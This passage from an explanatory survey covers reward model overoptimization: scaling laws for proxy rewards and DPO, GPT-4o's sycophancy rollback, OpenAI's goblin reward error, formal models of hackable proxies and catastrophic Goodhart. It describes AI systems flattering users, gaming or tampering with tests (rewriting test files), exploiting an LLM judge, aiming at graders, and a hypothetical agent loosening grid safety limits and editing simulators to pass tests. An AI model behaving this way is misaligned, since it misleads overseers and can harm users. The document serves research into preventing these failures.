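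Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

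Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward, but it did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. The penalty made training settle earlier, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β·d·ln k, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances can be added together, but the researchers didn't test these assumptions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization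 but helps less with each round.

The gold model makes precise measurement possible, but it is still a reward model. If it shares a mistake with the proxies, such as overrating confident answers, exploiting that mistake raises both scores and looks like improvement in the experiment. With real people, the decline could therefore start earlier than these curves suggest. Gao and colleagues also point out that their design leaves out the gap between what people pick and what they want.

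### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall. The researchers trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the setting that keeps the policy near its reference model. GPT-4, rather than a gold reward model, judged how often the policy's summary beat a human-written one.

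As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fit the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. With loose limits on divergence, policies did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

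DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, but the model can still drift towards bad ones. The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response gains on the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The loss can keep falling while both responses become less likely, and researchers have often seen this happen. Since probabilities must add up to one, the lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the data. This isn't always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues found that as the chosen responses became less likely, performance first improved and then declined.

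The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was also a poor guide to which training run wrote the best summaries. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no correlation with the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

Weaker models and tighter limits on divergence both made the implicit reward depend more on length. Correcting for length during training did not stop performance from peaking and then declining, and it may have made the decline worse.

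### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons help, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, or K, the KL divergence that the developer allows, whichever is smaller.

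Their theory treats optimization as a choice among a large number of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. The reference policy picks without regard to reward. Under these assumptions, no method of any kind can achieve an average gain above

σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

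The two quantities in the minimum come from separate arguments. A policy that stays near its reference can't put all its probability on the best responses, so its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K), which is fairly tight. For best-of-16, it is 1.92σ, while the gain with a perfect reward model would be 1.77σ.

The other argument is about how much information the comparisons contain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The logarithm arises because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 16 is 1.77σ above average, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.24σ above.

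Suppose that 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt (p = 0.01) and that the KL limit is loose enough to have no effect. The third column gives the point at which the limit stops having an effect.

| Comparisons (M) | Relevant responses, at most about | KL limit (K) above which data sets the ceiling | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 600 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
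| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |
| 30,000,000 | 600,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 300,000 to 30 million, raises the ceiling from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. Judging by the table, each tenfold increase in data justifies raising the KL limit by about 2.3. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and going beyond that can't raise the ceiling.

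Aouad and colleagues also prove that this rate of growth is achievable. Their construction picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair of them. With 300,000 comparisons, it uses about 775 responses. Only about eight of these are relevant to a typical prompt, and the best of the eight is less than 1.4σ above average. For a dataset of this size, the level they prove achievable is therefore far below the 4.2σ ceiling. The gap narrows to a factor of √2 only when M and K are very large.

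To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a small Qwen model, and had the gold model judge 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n.

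The peak gain rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation across ten amounts of data, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M and 80.3% for one in √M. The pattern held for the larger proxies, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Random noise that flipped a third of the labels made the fit slightly looser but didn't change its shape.

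The evidence against fast growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root specifically. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fit that proxy slightly better than the square root did. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ after rescaling by at most about 4% of the total rise. The square root did fit the larger proxies better, by small but statistically significant margins when the labels were free of noise.

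The design also leaves it unclear how much of the gain from larger datasets came from more comparisons and how much came from more varied prompts. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer who collected thousands of extra comparisons on the same few prompts might gain much less.

The theory's assumptions also differ from the experiment's conditions more than the close fit suggests. In the theory, comparisons help only with the responses they involve, but the experiment tested the proxies on new prompts and responses, so they had to generalize. The theory represents this generalization only through the single number p. The researchers checked the gold scores on four prompts and found that they weren't quite normally distributed. They haven't tested the formula with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement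 learning.

The theory also doesn't explain why the true reward falls after the peak, because its ceiling only levels off as K grows. The proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing harder against such a model can't lower the true reward on average. Real reward models don't have this property on unfamiliar responses, so further training against them can make a policy worse.

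### Flattery in GPT-4o

The clearest case in a widely used product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits quirks in the people who evaluate it instead of improving its answers.

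OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

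OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned ratings into rewards. A response written during training has no rating yet, so the reward presumably came from a model that predicted ratings. If so, predicting them more accurately wouldn't have helped, because many users liked the flattering answers. A small group of users who tried the new model before launch seemed to prefer it. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't cover this kind of failure, in which the reward model agrees with the labels but the labels don't match what is good for people. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

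OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about users' mental health. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people this affected. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours and ended the behavior.

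This case is weaker evidence of overoptimization than the laboratory curves. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and published no measurements of reward and quality during training. But the case shows that a mistaken reward can pass a large developer's checks when those checks rely on the same kind of approval as the reward.

### A reward for goblins

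A later, almost harmless case shows how a reward error can spread from one setting to others. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. A reward signal used to train that personality had accidentally favored metaphors involving creatures.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as other modes. The remaining third came from modes that the faulty signal wasn't meant to affect, and The Decoder attributes this spread to a feedback loop in training.

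OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy mode. So an accurate reward in one domain doesn't guarantee good behavior there if the same policy also learns from a faulty reward in another. A slight tendency to overstate medical certainty could spread in the same way and be much harder to find than mentions of goblins, which are easy to notice and count.

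### When the grader is a test

Agents that write code or use software can also exploit the automatic tests that reward them. These tests err mostly by failing to check something, and a developer who notices the gap can add a test. A learned reward model, by contrast, can misjudge any response by an amount that nobody knows in advance. Correcting it takes new comparisons, and the effect on other responses is hard to predict.

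An agent with access to files and software may also be able to interfere with the grading. Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, an agent is gaming the reward if it writes code to handle a test's specific inputs, but tampering if it rewrites the test file. A more accurate reward model would help with gaming, but tampering calls for better software security. Reports of agents cheating on tests are therefore serious evidence about optimization, but weak evidence about how well learned reward models represent preferences.

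Language models that act as judges fall in between, because they often apply an explicit rubric but can still misread a response. Wahi describes a production system that used a judge's verdicts to revise the instructions for another model, which had to identify defects and explain its reasoning. After one revision copied vocabulary that the judge favored, the share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real stayed the same. Changing a prompt can therefore be enough to exploit a judge, without retraining the model.

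All these exploits can arise without the policy having any notion of a grader, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A more capable model might instead work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. OpenAI's Alignment Blog describes a test for this, in which researchers first train a model on synthetic documents claiming that its grader prefers a certain coding style. If the model then switches to that style, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like the style, or the documents may just have brought the style to mind. The researchers therefore add a conflict, in which the grader supposedly prefers one thing and the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and see which preference the model follows.

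Gao and colleagues believed their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the formulas for their curves might not hold for models that are.

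## Can a small error in a reward model lead to catastrophe?

The failures described so far were recoverable. Researchers could stop a training run early, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. According to an older argument, a far more capable optimizer could turn a slight error about human values into an irreversible disaster. Formal models support part of this argument, but in those models the kind of error matters much more than its average size.

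### The argument that value is fragile

The best-known version of the argument that a small error can lead to catastrophe is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of those values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery but not the discovery itself. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value. He leaves most of the supporting argument to his other essays.

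Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples remove a whole component of value, whereas a model trained on a lot of data tends to get everything slightly wrong. A face drawn without a nose looks terrible, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and leaving out boredom is the same kind of mistake. Grace also points out that people's values differ, so an AI system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than a future run by other people. She says nobody knows how close to human values is close enough. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

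The analogy with face generation applies less well to optimization. An image generator produces typical faces, but a policy trained against a reward model moves towards whatever scores highest. This is more like searching for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, which may not look like a face. People are also very good at spotting malformed faces, while raters often miss what is wrong with an answer.

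Some small errors do little harm even under unlimited optimization. *On the fragility of values*, an online post, argues that adding a small wrong term to a complete description of human values does little damage. This is easy to prove if a proxy's score for every outcome is within ε of that outcome's true value. The best outcome then scores at most ε below its true value, and the outcome the optimizer picks has a true value at most ε below its score. Since the optimizer picks the highest score, the result is at most 2ε worse than the best possible. But no benchmark can establish that the error stays within ε for every outcome, including outcomes nobody has thought of.

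Grace writes that she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. The formal models offer some candidates.

### Leaving out something people care about

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could improve its proxy score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

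Suppose ten units can be divided between x and y, and some are unused at the start. True utility is ln x + ln y, but the proxy measures only x.

| State (x, y) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1.4 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 2.8 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | about 0 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 9.99 | −2.3 |

At first the robot uses the six spare units, and everyone gains. After that, it can raise x only by taking from y. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.09 and lowers true utility by 2.3, and the next step of the same kind would lower true utility by the same amount again.

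This result depends on two assumptions. First, y can fall very low. If something outside the robot's control kept y above about 0.42, the final state would be no worse than the start. Second, returns diminish, which makes the last units of y extremely valuable. If true utility were simply x + y, moving a unit from y to x would not change it, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that true utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state.

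Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also rules out by-products, because raising any attribute always uses up resources. But a commenter on *On the fragility of values* notes that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Something people value could likewise be a by-product of something the proxy counts. For example, a reward model that scored only the correctness of a proof might still encourage clear steps, because they help a policy avoid mistakes.

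As Grace points out, a learned reward model is more likely to give an attribute the wrong weight than to ignore it. To test this with the same example, suppose the robot fully optimizes the proxy ln x + w ln y, where the correct weight w is 1.

| Weight on y | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | (6.7, 3.3) | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | (9.1, 0.9) | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | (9.9, 0.1) | about 0 |
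| 0 | (10, 0) | falls without limit |

Even if the weight is a tenth of its correct value, the person ends up better off than at (2, 2). The weight has to be wrong by a factor of about 23 before full optimization leaves her worse off than she started. So far Grace seems to be right.

But these proxies all have diminishing returns. Suppose a reward model was trained only on outcomes near (5, 5), where a unit of x is worth the same as a unit of y, and learned the proxy x + 0.9y. Near (5, 5), it ranks most pairs of outcomes correctly. But the proxy always increases when a unit is moved from y to x, however little y is left, so the robot moves all of y to x. A 10% error in the weight therefore has the same result as leaving y out. Yudkowsky's conclusion can follow from a small error on familiar outcomes if the reward model extrapolates badly.

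Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The first is to make the robot leave omitted attributes as they are, so that it stops at (8, 2) and keeps the gain. This is hard in practice because the developer may not know what the proxy omits. The second is for the person to keep changing the proxy to count whatever she currently cares about most. At (8, 2) that is y, and switching to it sends the robot back towards (5, 5). This is guaranteed to work only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks. If the robot could destroy a lot of y for a tiny gain in x, she would have no guaranteed benefit, and her safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

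### Proxies that can never mislead

A stricter approach is to ask for a proxy that no amount of optimization can turn against the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises its expected value can never lower the true one.

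The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. It ranks one plan above another only if the first cleans more of the two rewarded rooms, and each extra room is worth as much to the owner as a clean kitchen.

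This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing. This policy scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The same thing happens in general because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If those frequencies are coordinates, policies with the same expected reward lie on a plane, and the planes for different values are parallel. Unless a second reward function's planes are parallel to the first's, some small change in the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomized policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true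 reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, are considered, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

A useful unhackable proxy, meaning one that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, can exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues claimed that one always exists as long as at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition: the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. A proxy that isn't constant across the two ranks them either correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or in reverse, which makes it hackable.

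These results make almost every learned reward model hackable, but the resulting harm can be very small. If the cleaning robot's proxy assigns 1 to the attic and bedroom and 0.999 to the kitchen, it mistakenly ranks cleaning the attic 99.95% of the time above always cleaning the kitchen. The owner loses 0.0005 of a clean room from this mistake.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts policies that training would never find, and it treats underrating a good policy as seriously as overrating a bad one. They also say that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is therefore stronger than their theorems, which show only that developers can't rely on a learned reward to be safe under every possible kind of optimization. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled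 setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, whether optimizing the proxy will do more harm than leaving the system alone. In the ten-unit example, optimizing a proxy with a tenth of the correct weight on y leaves the person better off than at (2, 2), even though the proxy ranks (9.1, 0.9) above the better state (5, 5).

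### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its success depends on how rare extreme errors are. They treat the proxy score as true utility plus an error, which is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

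The table compares one error of each kind. In both cases, a new policy moves 0.1% of its probability to outputs with errors above a million, which adds at least 1,000 to the average proxy score.

| Chance of an error above x | Chance of an error above a million | KL divergence of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x² (heavy-tailed) | one in a trillion | 0.02 |
| e^(−x) (light-tailed) | e^(−1,000,000) | about 1,000 |

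The first divergence is about 0.02, which is 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²), or 0.021, minus about 0.001 for the slight drop in the probability of everything else. With the heavy-tailed error, moving one millionth of the probability to outputs with errors above a billion also adds at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy score, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If true utility is light-tailed, that policy's true utility can't rise much above the reference policy's.

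The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing. In the example, 99.9% of the time the policy behaves as it did before optimization. The harm from the remaining 0.1% depends on what those outputs do. A user who gets a string of nonsense can ask again, but an agent operating a computer might delete a company's records.

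Also, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still raise true utility. They expect trouble when a developer holds the divergence fixed, because a policy that already gets very high scores from rare outputs can then gain more by making those outputs more extreme, and it may lower the quality of its other outputs in the process.

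If the error is light-tailed, limiting KL divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but for those within one standard deviation of average it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling responses that got a lucky error, because truly exceptional responses are even rarer. However hard a system selects, average quality levels off at about 1. (Kwa and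 colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores come from responses near the top of the middling range.)

This kind of dependence may explain why true reward declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though reward models seem to have light tails. True reward can fall without extreme errors if the features that earn a response an undeserved score also make it worse.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

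Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normally distributed, while the distribution of Starling's scores was ambiguous. When Starling scored 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model, the distribution looked light-tailed.

Sampling is a poor way to study events as rare as the example's one dangerous output in a trillion, so the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score with a KL divergence of 13, more than that from picking the best of 60,000 responses. This is reassuring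 for this reward model, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings.

Later work has only partly rechecked this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often appear light-tailed on familiar prompts, as did their own small one. But they describe an attack that searches for token patterns and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high scores. So a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary responses and still give extreme scores to text that only a deliberate search or a long training run would find.

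Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially to study their effect. They raised the size of each score from their small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the results. The transformation makes high scores enormous but doesn't change the order of any two responses, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. With a KL penalty, the score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

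The collapse didn't happen when the researchers replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of an output much more heavily. One version of it is

D₂ = ln Σ p(y)² / q(y)

where p and q are again the probabilities under the new policy and the reference policy. In the one-in-a-trillion example, the KL divergence was 0.02, but D₂ is about 13.8. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy score for many heavy-tailed rewards, though not for tails as heavy as 1/x². Their experiment may overstate the advantage, because they used the same penalty strength throughout and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than KL. Some of the improvement could come simply from a stronger penalty.

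Best-of-n sampling offers similar protection because it can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. With 1,000 candidates, an output that had a one-in-a-trillion chance rises to at most a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The remaining candidate is mistaking a means for a goal, which can occur without extreme scores. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that treats vegetables as her goal will cook more of them when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

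*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to introduce a model in which a slight mistake of this kind leads to the worst possible outcome. The model has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay, or move to a terminal state with a large reward M and then return to the common state. The instrumental state could represent filling in a grant application, which is unpleasant but leads to the grant.

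Let M be 100 and ε be 1 in 1,000. An agent that always moves on completes a cycle in about 1,002 steps and earns 99, or about 0.1 per step. Suppose a reward model gives the instrumental state +1 instead of −1, an error of 2 on a scale where the real goal is worth 100. Under this proxy, staying in the instrumental state forever earns 1 per step, while continuing to the goal earns about 0.1. The agent that maximizes the proxy therefore fills in applications forever and never submits one. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. A proxy reward of 0.11 for the instrumental state would have been enough to cause this.

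This mistake can come from a common way of training reward models, in which people compare short clips of behavior. Developers fit the model as if people judged only what happens in each clip, but people also think about what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by where they lead, then even with unlimited data the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state, plus a constant. In the example, the learned reward is about 99 higher for the instrumental state than for the common state, and about 100 higher for the terminal state than for the common state. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of the wrong reward. Longer clips reduce the confusion but, Marklund and colleagues argue, don't remove it.

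This kind of confusion may be why some of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents got stuck repeating exploratory movements, which are useful only as a means of scoring points.

Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this three-state model. They expect similar failures where the best states are hard to revisit, and where an agent can stay in a useful but unpleasant state indefinitely. A chatbot whose whole response gets one score has less opportunity to fail this way, because it can't collect the same reward repeatedly. The danger is greater for an agent that gets a reward at each step of a long task, such as a research agent rewarded for every source it opens.

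### Errors that are dangerous at any average size

A reward model's average error depends on how often the reference policy produces each output, and optimization changes those frequencies. If a new policy makes no output more than c times as likely as before, the average size of the error can grow by at most a factor of c. Best-of-16 sampling makes no output more than 16 times as likely, so a very small average error stays fairly small.

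In the heavy-tailed example, an output with an error of a million and a probability of one in a trillion adds only a millionth to the average error before optimization, but the new policy makes some outputs a billion times as likely. In the grant example, the reward model is wrong by 2 in a state that a well-behaved agent occupies for about one step in 1,000, so the average error is 0.002 per step. The agent that maximizes the proxy spends nearly all its time in that state, which raises the average error to about 2. The proxy x + 0.9y fails on outcomes that may never appear in the training data, in which case they add nothing to the measured error.

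An error can be dangerous even if it is small on average, provided that it makes a bad output score above the good ones and optimization can make that output common. Some errors don't meet this condition, such as adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt. A reward model that is never wrong by more than a small amount isn't dangerous either, however often it is wrong.

None of these models specifies how much harm a bad output does outside the model. The same faulty score could lead a chatbot to write a useless paragraph or an agent to shut down a hospital's computers. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore also requires that the policy can find the reward model's worst errors, that it has enough power to act on them at scale, and that nobody can change the reward.

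## How much information about human preferences would be enough?

If nobody can change a reward model once a powerful system is optimizing it, the reward model must already contain everything about human preferences that the system will need. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum for this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Under their assumptions, the minimum can be millions or trillions of bits. With fewer bits, a sufficiently capable optimizer does worse than a system with no information.

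### Two kinds of ignorance

In this model, an outcome is everything a system will observe in the future. For a coding agent, it is the whole sequence of future prompts, data and test logs. People give each outcome a true reward r\* between −1 and 1. The developer supplies a proxy reward r̂ before the agent has learned anything about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

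Neither reward depends on how the agent produced the outcome. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. These objectives are appealing because a developer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two ways of being uninformed. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the best average true reward that a policy can get if it is chosen without using any information about the environment or people's preferences.

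Suppose a superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly maximizes a random function of its camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever strange images score highest. Its objective contains no information about the environment or people's preferences, and V̄ is the best average true reward from fully optimizing such an objective. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold V† between the two.

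Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, people keep running the grid as they do now. If it acts at random, it probably can't get a code change accepted. But suppose it is very capable, and its proxy rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the risk of a huge blackout rises. A developer who foresaw this trick could rule it out, but they argue there are too many such tricks to list.

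The gap between V̄ and V₀ is a premise of the argument. The robot story makes it plausible, but the paper does not prove it. The threshold can also lie just below V₀, so some "catastrophes" under this definition would be small losses.

### The minimum number of bits

The main theorem concerns mutual information, written I(r\*; r̂), which is the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. Any proxy that reaches the threshold must satisfy

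I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ b) / p

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one landing heads with probability a and the other with probability b. The baseline b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward from optimizing an uninformed objective. The quantity p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's expected attainability is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

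If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.001, D is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5005), or about 4 bits. Dividing D by p gives the minimum number of bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so at least that many comparisons are needed. The last column shows this number relative to the 40 million comparisons in Skywork's large training set.

| Highest expected attainability | Minimum information | Multiple of Skywork's 40 million labels |
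|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | 0.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits | 100 |
| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | 100,000 |

Real labels carry less than one bit each because raters make mistakes and disagree. If a quarter of labels are wrong at random, each carries at most 0.19 bits, so collecting 4 million bits would take about 21 million comparisons.

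A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. All the outcomes are randomly sorted into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent discovers which group it is and picks the outcome there with the highest proxy reward. But the developer has to choose the proxy without knowing the group, so a safe outcome must have the highest proxy reward in at least half of the groups.

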